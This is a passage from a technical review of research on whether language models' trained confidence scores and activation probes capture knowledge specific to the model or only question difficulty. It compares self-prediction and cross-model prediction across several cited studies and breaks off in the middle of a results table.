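For Qwen2.5-1.5B, problem length predicted success better than the linear probe did. On coding problems, word counts predicted success nearly as well as the probe or better, while length was a poor predictor. Comparing a probe with length alone can therefore make the probe look much more informative than it is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for its probe against 0.657 for prompt length. It also removes the linear effect of prompt length from the activations, but not the effects of other properties of the prompt, such as the words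 that name the type of problem.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on how school students performed. From the same activations, linear probes predicted the students' difficulty ratings much better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for the students and 0.40 to 0.64 for the models. This fits the concern of Kadavath and colleagues that a confidence score might estimate how hard a question is in general. Part of the gap may come from noise, since the researchers estimated the success rates from only 5 or 50 attempts per problem. Probes trained on the model's own record still predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did, so the activations held some information specific to the model.

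### Confabulation in small models

A model that doesn't know an answer can refuse or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) built a set of 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. The baselines used either word counts or simple features of the question, such as its length, capital letters and any year it mentioned. Some also used the topic, either alone or with the label "well-known", "obscure" or "post-cutoff". Kazei credits the hidden state only with the accuracy that a probe adds to the best of these baselines.

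Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state added very little to predictions of whether its answer would be right. The probe was 82.4% accurate, and the best baseline was 80.0% accurate. On obscure questions, the probe was 2.5 points worse than the best baseline. Kazei notes that margins of a point or two mean little, because the study picks the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines. The hidden state was more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or confabulate, where the probe led by 7.4 points.

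Llama 3.2 3B gave a different result. On samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its probe beat the best baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama refused far more often, but most of its margin remained after Kazei removed the refusals. When tested on a different question set, Llama's probes also kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B kept none on average.

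Kazei suggests that the cause may be Llama 3's post-training, which included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. The study can't test this because the models differ in many other ways.

Llama's margin on PopQA also doesn't yet show that the probe detects particular facts, because a probe that measured only the model's familiarity with the name could easily beat the word-count baseline. That baseline can pick up that PopQA's questions about countries are easy, but it captures much less about fame, because it ignores any word that appears in only one training question, and most names in a sample of 800 questions occur only once. Restricting the test to obscure facts in Kazei's own set partly controls for fame. Llama's margin there was 12.3 points, but the set has only 153 such questions and the uncertainty interval includes zero.

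### Comparing two answers to the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. In the main task, the model reasoned through logic puzzles before answering "True", "False" or "Unknown". A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer.

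The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. That lead shrank considerably when Kirin considered puzzle difficulty. The number of reasoning steps a puzzle needs and the length of the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.686. A word-count classifier that saw the puzzle and the same 48 tokens reached 0.641.

On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the baseline used the token probabilities and six facts about each puzzle, including which option was correct. Its AUROC was 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the hidden states. Seo and colleagues' subtraction would leave almost nothing for the model side, yet a predictor that used both scored 0.734. Two predictors can evidently have nearly equal AUROCs while relying on partly different information, so adding the activations to a question-side baseline is a better test than subtracting one score from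 the other. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline was still uncertain (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109), and Kirin warns that it doesn't measure how much of the probe's information is difficulty.

Even this kind of test can go wrong if the surface features get too little weight. Earlier versions of the paper compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of surface features. In one dataset, the surface features got about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined predictor effectively ignored them.

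Kirin also compared right and wrong answers the model gave to the same puzzle. The puzzle's topic, format, length and difficulty are the same for both answers, so no cue in the question can distinguish them. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline.

This shows that the probe detected something beyond the question, but that signal may have been visible in the wording as well as in the model's internal state, because a word-count classifier that read the same 48 tokens did equally well, at 75%. In most pairs the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe performed well only on those pairs (76%, compared with 52% on the rest), so it may have been detecting signs of hurried reasoning. The results on GSM8K and on a related model were inconclusive.

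The same comparison can't work for a confidence score taken at the end of the question, before the model answers. A model has the same activations every time it reads the same question, so its right and wrong answers to that question would have the same score. To hold the question fixed, researchers have to compare different models.

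## Whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model does

If trained confidence depends on a particular model's stored knowledge, Llama should predict its own errors better than an equally capable model such as Qwen does. Both models receive the question, but only Llama's activations can reflect whether Llama retrieved the answer. If Qwen predicts just as well after training on Llama's record of right and wrong answers, Llama's access to its own state seems to add nothing to the prediction.

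In most published tests, a second model predicts a model's errors about as well as the model itself does. But models trained on similar text tend to learn the same facts, so the second model can predict the first model's errors partly from what it has learned itself. When researchers tested only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not, they found a small advantage for self-prediction on factual questions and none in mathematics.

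### Allowing for differences in ability

A more capable model may predict errors better simply because it recognises more names or judges difficulty better. Researchers can cancel out this advantage by having each model predict both models' errors. Suppose model A's AUROC is 0.03 higher than model B's on either model's errors, before adding the 0.01 that each model gains when predicting its own. A then scores 0.04 higher than B on A's errors, and B scores 0.02 lower than A on B's errors. Either difference alone would misstate the benefit of self-prediction, but the average of 0.04 and −0.02 is 0.01, the amount each model gains.

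The comparison also depends on whether the predictor sees the answer. If it does, a second model that knows the subject can work out its own answer and check whether the first model's answer matches.

### Llama and Qwen predict each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* cites two earlier studies suggesting that confidence estimates can carry over between models. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) found that untrained Llama models sometimes gave more accurate confidence scores for GPT's answers than GPT did. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argued that prompting alone is not enough and that fine-tuning a model on graded answers gives estimates that transfer better.

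*Generalized Correctness Models* tested how well Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each predict their own correctness and the other's. Both models wrote free-form answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and a third model with access to the answer key graded them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 graded questions to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model would answer correctly, and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence. They tested the fine-tuned models on about 3,500 other questions.

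Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting that it would be correct would have done as well. The AUROCs are therefore more useful than these accuracy figures.

| Model answering | Model predicting | AUROC, answer hidden | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
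| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

With the answer hidden, Qwen predicted Llama's errors slightly better than Llama did, but its lead was larger when predicting its own. Averaging the two comparisons gives a self-prediction advantage of about 0.013, compared with 0.009 for the pair Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

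All three numbers are positive, but they are too small to mean much. The paper reports Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own errors in both of the smaller pairs, with an AUROC of 0.719 in one and 0.730 in the other. If repeating the same test can shift the score by 0.011, these data can neither establish an advantage of 0.01 nor rule it out. The paper's conclusion that models have "little self-knowledge" for this purpose is fair for MMLU, but the data don't show that they have none.

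With the answer shown, Qwen was far better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. The paper attributes this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU right. Independence may also help, because a model that was confident in a wrong answer when it wrote it will probably still rate it as correct, while another model may not make the same mistake. Averaged over both directions, the large models were worse at judging their own answers by about 0.017, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B by about 0.014. Tests that show the answer therefore put self-prediction at a disadvantage, which supports Seo and colleagues' preference for confidence scores taken before the model answers.

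A large difference in ability can outweigh any advantage a model has in judging its own answers. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while the 27-billion-parameter version judged the same answers with 83.1%. When five small models rated one another without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five.

### One predictor for eight models

If self-knowledge adds little, a predictor should gain more from seeing how well many different models have performed. *Generalized Correctness Models* tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the graded MMLU answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt named the model that had given the answer. For comparison, the researchers also trained eight separate copies of Qwen3-8B, one for each model.

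The joint predictor had a higher AUROC than the separate predictors for all eight models, averaging 0.866 compared with 0.825. Both approaches were well calibrated, with average ECEs of 0.024 and 0.026. The joint predictor also worked on models that were not in its training data. Its AUROC for Phi-3-mini was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record, and for Qwen3-32B the two were nearly equal.

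Part of this gain comes from longer training, because the joint predictor had eight times as many training examples as each separate one. Training the separate predictor for Llama3.1-8B until it stopped improving raised its AUROC from 0.857 to 0.894. The joint predictor reached 0.912 when trained the same way, so its lead fell from 0.033 to 0.018.

Most of these results come from predictors that saw the answer. For Llama3.1-8B, the paper also measured how much each piece of information added.

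| What the predictor sees | Separate predictor, AUROC | Joint predictor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Only the first row bears on question-side information. Llama3.1-8B had an AUROC of only 0.728 when fine-tuned to predict its own errors from the question. The joint predictor, which learned from the records of eight models, did clearly better even though it had no access to Llama's activations. When it could see the chosen letter, removing the target model's name lowered its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so it had mostly learned things that apply to language models in general.

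The joint predictor is useful for systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low. When at most 5% of the answers given were allowed to be wrong, it gave Llama3-70B 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama's own P(True) score did, and 10.8% more than a separately trained predictor. But the P(True) score came from a model with no confidence training and had an AUROC of only 0.584, so the comparison with it isn't a fair test of self-knowledge.

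The joint predictor's calibration transferred less well to new kinds of question than to new models. After training on MMLU, the predictor separated right from wrong answers on TriviaQA as well as one trained on TriviaQA (AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895). Its ECE was much worse, at 0.105 compared with 0.023, though recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced this to 0.031. The predictor could see the answers, so its good AUROC may reflect Qwen3-8B's knowledge of trivia, and doesn't show that what it learned about which MMLU questions are hard also applied to TriviaQA.

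### Predicting other kinds of behaviour

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested models' knowledge of their own behaviour more broadly, with a benchmark of nine tasks. In each task, a model answers a question such as whether a change to the prompt would change its answer, and the researchers check the reply against what the model does.

The self-accuracy task comes closest to measuring confidence. The model estimates its probability of answering a question correctly, and the researchers sample several answers to measure the true rate. The score is 1 minus the squared difference between the two. By default, however, the prompt reveals the correct answer, so the model only has to predict whether it would agree with it. Its estimate can still be far off. On one question from a test of social bias, Claude Opus 4.7 saw that the official answer was A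 and estimated a 60% chance that it would choose A, but it chose B in all five samples, for a score of 0.64.

Six leading models averaged 0.789 on this task, or 0.759 when the prompt hid the correct answer. That sounds respectable until one considers a model that says 50% every time. It can never be off by more than 0.5, so it scores at least 0.75. Without the correct answer in front of them, the models were thus at most 0.009 better than a constant. (Zeng and colleagues count unreadable replies as complete failures by default, which may have lowered the averages a little.)

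Zeng and colleagues also tested whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. The task was to estimate how likely a change to the prompt is to alter a model's answer. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B could predict Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama could. Self-prediction did have an advantage between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so the results were mixed. They conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether it is predicting itself.

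The questions come from sets on school mathematics, coding, safety and social bias. None of these sets mainly tests factual recall, where a model's private state seems most likely to matter.

### Why an outsider's success can mislead

An outside model's activations reflect both the question and what that model knows. So if it predicts another model's errors as accurately as that model predicts its own, this doesn't show that the question alone contains all the useful information.

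Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions that look equally hard to any reader. Each model answers 500 correctly. Because they trained on much the same web text, they are both right on 400 and both wrong on another 400. Each model's activations indicate exactly which questions it answers correctly.

A probe on model A's activations predicts A's errors with an AUROC of 1. A probe on model B's activations can only detect whether B knows the answer, but it still predicts A's errors with an AUROC of 0.80, because B is right on 80% of the questions A gets right and on 20% of those A gets wrong. If a researcher attributed everything B's probe can predict to the question, they would credit the question with 0.30 of the 0.50 improvement over guessing. The correct figure is zero, because nothing in the question helps predict A's errors.

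The probe on the other model can even do as well as the probe on A. If A's activations were a less reliable guide to its own knowledge and gave the wrong reading 20% of the time, the probe on A would also have an AUROC of 0.80. A would then appear to have no private information, even though private information was the only kind available.

A peer model therefore tends to overstate the question-side share, while Seo and colleagues' small sBERT encoder tends to understate it. The true share probably lies between the two estimates.

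There is direct evidence that one model's uncertainty is related to other models' errors. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* tested eight models on 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics. It defined a problem's difficulty for a given model as the share of the other seven that got it wrong, so that the model's own result couldn't affect the measure. It then computed rank correlations between this difficulty and several measures of that model's uncertainty. One was how often the model's answers disagreed across seven rewordings of a problem that kept its meaning. Another, semantic entropy, measures how much repeated answers to the same problem differ in meaning.

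| Sign of uncertainty | Correlation when the model is right | Correlation when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between rewordings | 0.486 | 0.179 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.437 | 0.138 |
| Length of the solution | 0.535 | 0.211 |
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.142 | 0.164 |

Even when a model solved a problem, its answers were less stable if other models tended to fail on it. A probe on Qwen's activations could therefore predict Llama's errors from signs that Qwen's answers were unstable. Stated confidence showed a similar but weaker pattern. Across all problems, solved or not, models tended to state lower confidence on those that were harder for other models, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.39.

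None of these signals came from confidence training. The table covers only mathematics, although disagreement between rewordings also correlated with difficulty on MMLU, reading comprehension and logic problems (0.24 to 0.48). The study can't determine why a model is uncertain. The problem may visibly have many steps, in which case the shared signal comes from the question, or the models may all lack the same knowledge.

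### Testing only where the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues designed their study to remove this overlap. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three factual question sets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA without its supporting passages) and two mathematics sets (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained probes to predict which questions it answered correctly, one using its own activations and others using those of the other two models. They took activations from every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs.

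On the full factual sets, Llama and Qwen showed no advantage in predicting their own errors. Gemma did, but its activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' errors, so better representations in general could explain its advantage. In mathematics, for all three models, a probe on another model's activations predicted errors as well as a probe on the model's own.

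Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes again, for each pair, on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. These made up between 16% and 24% of the questions in the factual sets, which left at least 800 for every comparison.

Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions and used these subsets only for testing. Retraining on the subsets would have given misleading results. On the 200 questions where A and B disagree in the example above, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so a new probe on B's activations would only have to learn to reverse B's signal to predict A's correctness perfectly. B's activations would then seem to contain all of A's private knowledge, when the result was due to how the questions were selected.

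On the disagreement subsets, each model's own probe beat the best outside probe in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three question sets), and every difference was statistically significant. The same was true of a more flexible kind of probe. In mathematics, the outside probes did about as well as the model's own, or better.

### How large the advantage is

The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score, not that it scores five points higher. For example, if the outside probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the model's own has 0.525, the difference of 0.025 is 5% of the remaining 0.50.

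In a follow-up, Ashuach and colleagues added the much larger Qwen-3-32B as another outsider. The advantage was then 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, and seven of the nine comparisons stayed significant. The other two were both on Mintaka. Qwen-3-32B itself had an advantage of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but none on Mintaka.

The underlying scores can also be calculated from the published differences and percentages, and they are low. On the disagreement subsets, the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual sets. At the best layer, their AUROCs on these subsets rose to about 0.53 to 0.59. So when two models disagree about a fact, a probe on either one can barely predict whether that model is the correct one.

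These scores probably understate what the activations contain. A probe trained on all questions relies heavily on general difficulty, because that usually predicts errors. But general difficulty doesn't help determine which of two models got a particular question right, so it mostly adds noise on the subset. Grading mistakes add more noise. If 2% of each model's grades were wrong, independently of the other's, the mistakes would create about a sixth of the disagreements in a subset containing 20% of the questions.

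However, the disagreement subset may exaggerate the gap between the probes. A probe trained on B's activations learns that A is more likely to know an answer when B knows it. This is true on the full set, but on the disagreement subset A knows the answer only when B doesn't, so the outside probe's AUROC in the example falls from 0.80 to 0. A's own probe would then score higher even if it did no better than guessing, so a higher score doesn't prove that A's activations contain anything about A's knowledge.

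Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that a model's own probe might have some other advantage on harder questions near the boundary of what the model knows. They reply that such questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. But the outside probes would also lose more if B's signal were misleading them.

Their results can hold despite this problem because they tested every pair in both directions. If neither model's activations contained information about its own knowledge, neither outside probe would have a misleading signal, and we would have no reason to expect both models to predict themselves better. An advantage in both directions therefore means at least one of the two has such information. Since the advantage appeared for every pair among the three models, at least two must have it. This is good evidence that factual confidence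 can use model-side information, but the size of the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much.

The mathematics results also suggest that choosing questions on which models disagree doesn't automatically favour a model's own probe, since it had no advantage there. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can read. Another possible explanation is that the probes read the activations at the end of the question, when a model may already have retrieved a fact but hasn't started on a calculation. The models could then write up to 2,048 tokens of working on the mathematics problems, and whether they would make a mistake may not yet have been settled.

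### Where the advantage arises in the network

In the first layers, the models' own probes had no advantage on factual questions, and some did slightly worse than the outside probes. The advantage became reliable from around layer 10 to 15, about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers tested, and grew in the later layers. This fits the idea that early layers mainly process the wording, which is the same for every model, while later layers add the particular model's stored knowledge. On MATH, the difference stayed near zero throughout, and on GSM1K the outside probes were better at most depths.

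The later layers may add only familiarity with the entity. A second experiment by Ashuach and colleagues suggests how much of a probe's success could depend on that familiarity. They replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, preceded by "This text discusses". They gave the model this text and trained a new probe on the resulting activations to predict whether the model had answered the original question correctly.

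| Question set | Share of the original probe's improvement over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Mintaka | 53.7% |
| TriviaQA | 75.0% |
| HotpotQA | 73.5% |
| MATH | 75.6% |
| GSM1K | None |

In MATH, nouns such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic and therefore the likely difficulty. GSM1K consists of everyday word problems, whose difficulty doesn't depend on whether the story is about savings or sweets.

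Ashuach and colleagues take the factual results to suggest that much of the probe's information is familiarity with concepts. The experiment can't separate familiarity from knowledge of the fact, because a film's title and the noun "director" are together enough to convey the question. It also used the full question sets, where fame and topic help predict errors whichever model is used, so it doesn't show what produced the advantage on the disagreement subsets. Familiarity alone could have produced that advantage, since one model's training text may mention an entity more often than another's.

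## What confidence tracks after training

Seo and colleagues trained their probes on one kind of question and tested them on another. Doing the same with confidence training can show how much a model's confidence depends on what it has learned about particular topics.

### P(IK) on new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained P(IK) on trivia questions, using an added output. Early experiments in which the model instead wrote its confidence as a percentage showed no major gain. On new trivia questions, the largest model's scores were very well calibrated.

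They then tested the same model on four other tasks and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming together. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Trivia training only: AUROC | Brier | Training on four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
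| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones transferred to new tasks better than calibration did. After training on trivia, the model separated them very well on arithmetic, but its confidence scores were mostly too low on new tasks. On story completion, the scores were so uniformly low that assigning 50% to every answer would have given a better Brier score. Transfer improved with model size.

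A record of trivia topics can't explain the arithmetic result. General difficulty might, since anyone can see that problems with longer numbers are harder.

P(IK) also responded to extra text in the prompt, although training had used only questions without added context. Adding the relevant Wikipedia article raised the average score on trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones. For GSM8K problems, Kadavath and colleagues added part or all of a worked solution as a hint, and P(IK) generally rose with the amount shown. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly misled the model but produced lower scores than good hints. Hints written for a different problem lowered the score.

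P(IK) rises when an article is added to the prompt, even though the article doesn't make the entity in the question any more famous, so P(IK) can't be just a measure of fame. But another reader's confidence would rise too, as with the earlier rodeo question.

### Two models with different training text

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) was more than an estimate of general difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset. The other had trained on a single copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After the models' confidence training, they looked at the trivia questions that only one model got right.

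| | Average P(IK) on 650 questions only A got right | Average P(IK) on 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model was about 0.06 more confident on the questions it alone got right. If both had learned the same general difficulty, they would have been more confident on the same group of questions.

But a model could produce this pattern without using information about its own state. Suppose the extra web text had made B better at questions about television. Training B on its record of right and wrong answers would teach it to give high confidence on television questions, and training any other model on B's record would have the same effect.

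A second experiment dealt with that possibility by training both models on both records. Both had an AUROC of 0.863 on A's record, while on B's record B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846. The average self-prediction advantage is therefore about 0.013, the same as for the much larger Llama and Qwen models in *Generalized Correctness Models*. Kadavath and colleagues call the results mixed but encouraging. Familiarity could again explain B's advantage.

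### Ten models trained to predict their accuracy

Yax and colleagues studied which properties of an answer a model's confidence tracks after training. They describe their ten models as having 3 to 9 billion parameters, although one, phi-4, has 14 billion. The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. The questions came from three sets, two of which had both four-option and ten-option versions.

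| Question set | Options | Training questions | Topics kept for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4 or 10 | About 10,000 | Computer science, history, philosophy |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 4 | About 109,000 | Ophthalmology, physiology, skin |
| Arithmetic | 4 or 10 | 108,000 | Easy multiplication |

No topic appeared in both training and testing. The researchers also chose test topics on which each model was about as accurate as it was on the training topics, with average gaps of 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points.

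Every model was trained five times on each of the five versions to predict the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Training left the adapted network unable to answer questions, so in effect one copy of the model learned to predict the accuracy of another.

On the test topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it, with increases for every model and question set. However, the untrained models wrote their confidence as a percentage, while the trained models' confidence came from a probe, so this change may account for part of the rise.

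### Confident errors on medical questions

Despite the average of 0.73, trained confidence failed systematically on some questions. Yax and colleagues plotted it against accuracy for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the medical test questions, and the points formed a U. Confidence and accuracy were both high on questions where the model reliably chose the right option. Confidence was lower where its answers varied, but rose again on many questions where accuracy was close to zero, because the model reliably chose the same wrong option.

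Confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.81 and with output consistency at 0.94. Both figures come from one training run of one model, but the other models mostly showed the same pattern on the medical and academic questions.

A U is what one should expect from a model that knows its own answer probabilities and nothing else. Suppose those probabilities are calibrated, so that an option with probability p is right a fraction p of the time. The model's expected accuracy on a question, meaning the probability it can expect to have placed on the correct option, is then

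p₁² + p₂² + … + p_M².

For the earlier example with 97% on one option and 1% on each of the three others, this is 0.94. Its minimum is 0.25, when all four options are equally likely. The best forecast therefore rises with output consistency and never drops below chance, even when the model strongly favours a wrong option. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence never dropped below 25% either, although its accuracy often did. To report lower confidence, a model would need some evidence that the option it favours is wrong.

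### The reversal on arithmetic

On arithmetic, the same model did have such evidence. Its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84), and it gave low confidence to wrong answers that it produced consistently.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. Philosophy is a new topic for a model trained on biology and law, but easy multiplication lies between easy addition and medium multiplication, which were both in the training set. They checked this by testing every trained model on all five versions. They subtracted the correlation between confidence and output consistency from the correlation between confidence and accuracy, so a positive value means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

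| Training questions | Test questions | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All five versions | −0.13 |

Confidence followed accuracy more closely only when both the training and the test questions were arithmetic.

The researchers also measured distance for individual questions, using an embedding model to compute the average distance from each test question to the 100 nearest training questions. They then checked whether confidence was numerically closer to accuracy or to consistency. The farther a question was from the training data, the closer confidence was to consistency, with a correlation of 0.49.

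That correlation probably depends largely on arithmetic. In another version of the experiment, described below, confidence no longer tracked accuracy on arithmetic, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. If distance mattered much within the academic and medical questions, some of the correlation should have remained. The evidence that confidence behaves differently on arithmetic is therefore stronger than the evidence that distance has a gradual effect.

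### What the models learn first

Confidence began to track output consistency early in training, and the correlation then stayed stable. On the academic and medical sets, confidence took much longer to track accuracy on the training questions. It did so almost perfectly after repeated passes through the data, but this never generalized to the test topics. On arithmetic, confidence briefly tracked consistency more closely than accuracy, then switched to tracking accuracy on both the training and test questions.

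A network's final layers determine its answer probabilities, so a probe there might simply pick up output consistency. To rule this out, Yax and colleagues repeated the whole study with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence still correlated more with consistency (0.88) than with accuracy (0.76). On arithmetic, its correlation with accuracy (0.86) was no longer higher than its correlation with consistency (0.88).

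So output consistency, or something closely related to it, is available well before the final layers. But the training adjusted weights throughout the network, so the original model may not have had this information at the halfway point.

### A record of past performance

Yax and colleagues conclude that third-person self-monitoring, which is based on a record of past performance by topic, works only near the training data. Elsewhere, the model relies instead on first-person self-monitoring, which is based on how consistent its outputs are.

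The evidence for consistency is good, but something other than a topic record could explain the rest of the results. On the academic and medical questions, confidence came to favour accuracy only on the training questions, which the model may have memorised one by one. On arithmetic, the network could have learned to solve the problems, since it had 108,000 training examples and its target, the probability on the correct option, contains information about which option is correct. A network that can work out both the right answer and the original model's likely choice can predict a firm error without any record of topics. The paper doesn't test these possibilities.

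Whichever explanation is right, the study partly supports the worry that confidence relies on shortcuts. The best predictions of accuracy came from what the network had learned about particular questions or kinds of question, and this knowledge didn't help on new material. But the signal that did transfer appears to come from the model's own state, though it isn't the signal most users want.

Yax and colleagues didn't measure popularity, so their study doesn't show how much of either signal is due to it. In Ni and colleagues' film and song questions, token probabilities on wrong answers were higher when the named person often appeared in the same documents as the film or song. Confidence based on output consistency would presumably show the same pattern.

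The study also didn't test a predictor that saw only the question text. Such a predictor could predict some of the variation in consistency, because models tend to answer inconsistently on questions that are hard for other models too. A correlation of 0.94 on unfamiliar topics seems too high for it to match, but nobody has checked.

There is also some evidence that a model's activations may reveal its firm errors. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports results from two probes, one trained to find the correct option and the other to find the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model, so the activations contained information about the correct answer that the model did not use. However, the researchers trained the probes separately for each question set, so the improvement may partly come from patterns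 in the set that the probe learned and the model never knew.

### A probe that transfers between subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the trivia probe described earlier without changing the models. These are the AUROCs from their results table, averaged over the six models, for the probe, the text-embedding predictor and the models' stated confidence.

| Test questions | Text embeddings | Stated confidence | Probe |
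|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Outside trivia, the text predictor lost most of its advantage over guessing, while the probe transferred well to everything except the medals and GSM8K.

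The leads quoted earlier for the probe over the best alternative come from the paper's text, but its table doesn't support them. In the table, the probe led by only 6 to 12 points on birth years. On medals, its results ranged from a lead of about 10 points to a deficit of 4 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On simple arithmetic, the largest model's stated confidence scored 0.91, compared with 0.84 for its probe.

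The breadth of the training questions mattered. Probes trained on a single narrow subject transferred only sometimes, and their directions mostly had little in common. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this to mean that some of these probes learned dataset-specific cues.

Among Mistral 7B's correct answers to birth-year questions, the trivia-trained probe gave its highest scores to those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and its lowest to those about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was about A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model missed by ten years. A familiarity signal would produce this pattern, but these are only a handful of examples from one model, and a signal of real knowledge would also rank Einstein above Keith.

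The probe tended to give lower scores to "I don't know" replies than to ordinary wrong answers. Its training labels marked both as errors, so they did not teach it this difference. The difference suggests that the probe captures something related to whether the model answers, which again could be either familiarity or knowledge.

The results are consistent with those of Yax and colleagues if the probe picked up a general signal, such as how settled the model's answer was. They also match the 2022 results for P(IK), where training on trivia transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to GSM8K.

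### Confidence trained by reinforcement learning

Damani and colleagues used the combined reward described earlier to train Qwen2.5-7B to give its confidence after its reasoning and answer. The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Two paragraphs normally contain the information needed to answer. The researchers removed both from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model would see questions it couldn't reliably answer.

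For comparison, they trained a second model rewarded only for correctness, and separate classifiers to judge that model's answers. They tested all of these on HotpotQA questions with both key paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | HotpotQA: AUROC | ECE | Other sets: AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
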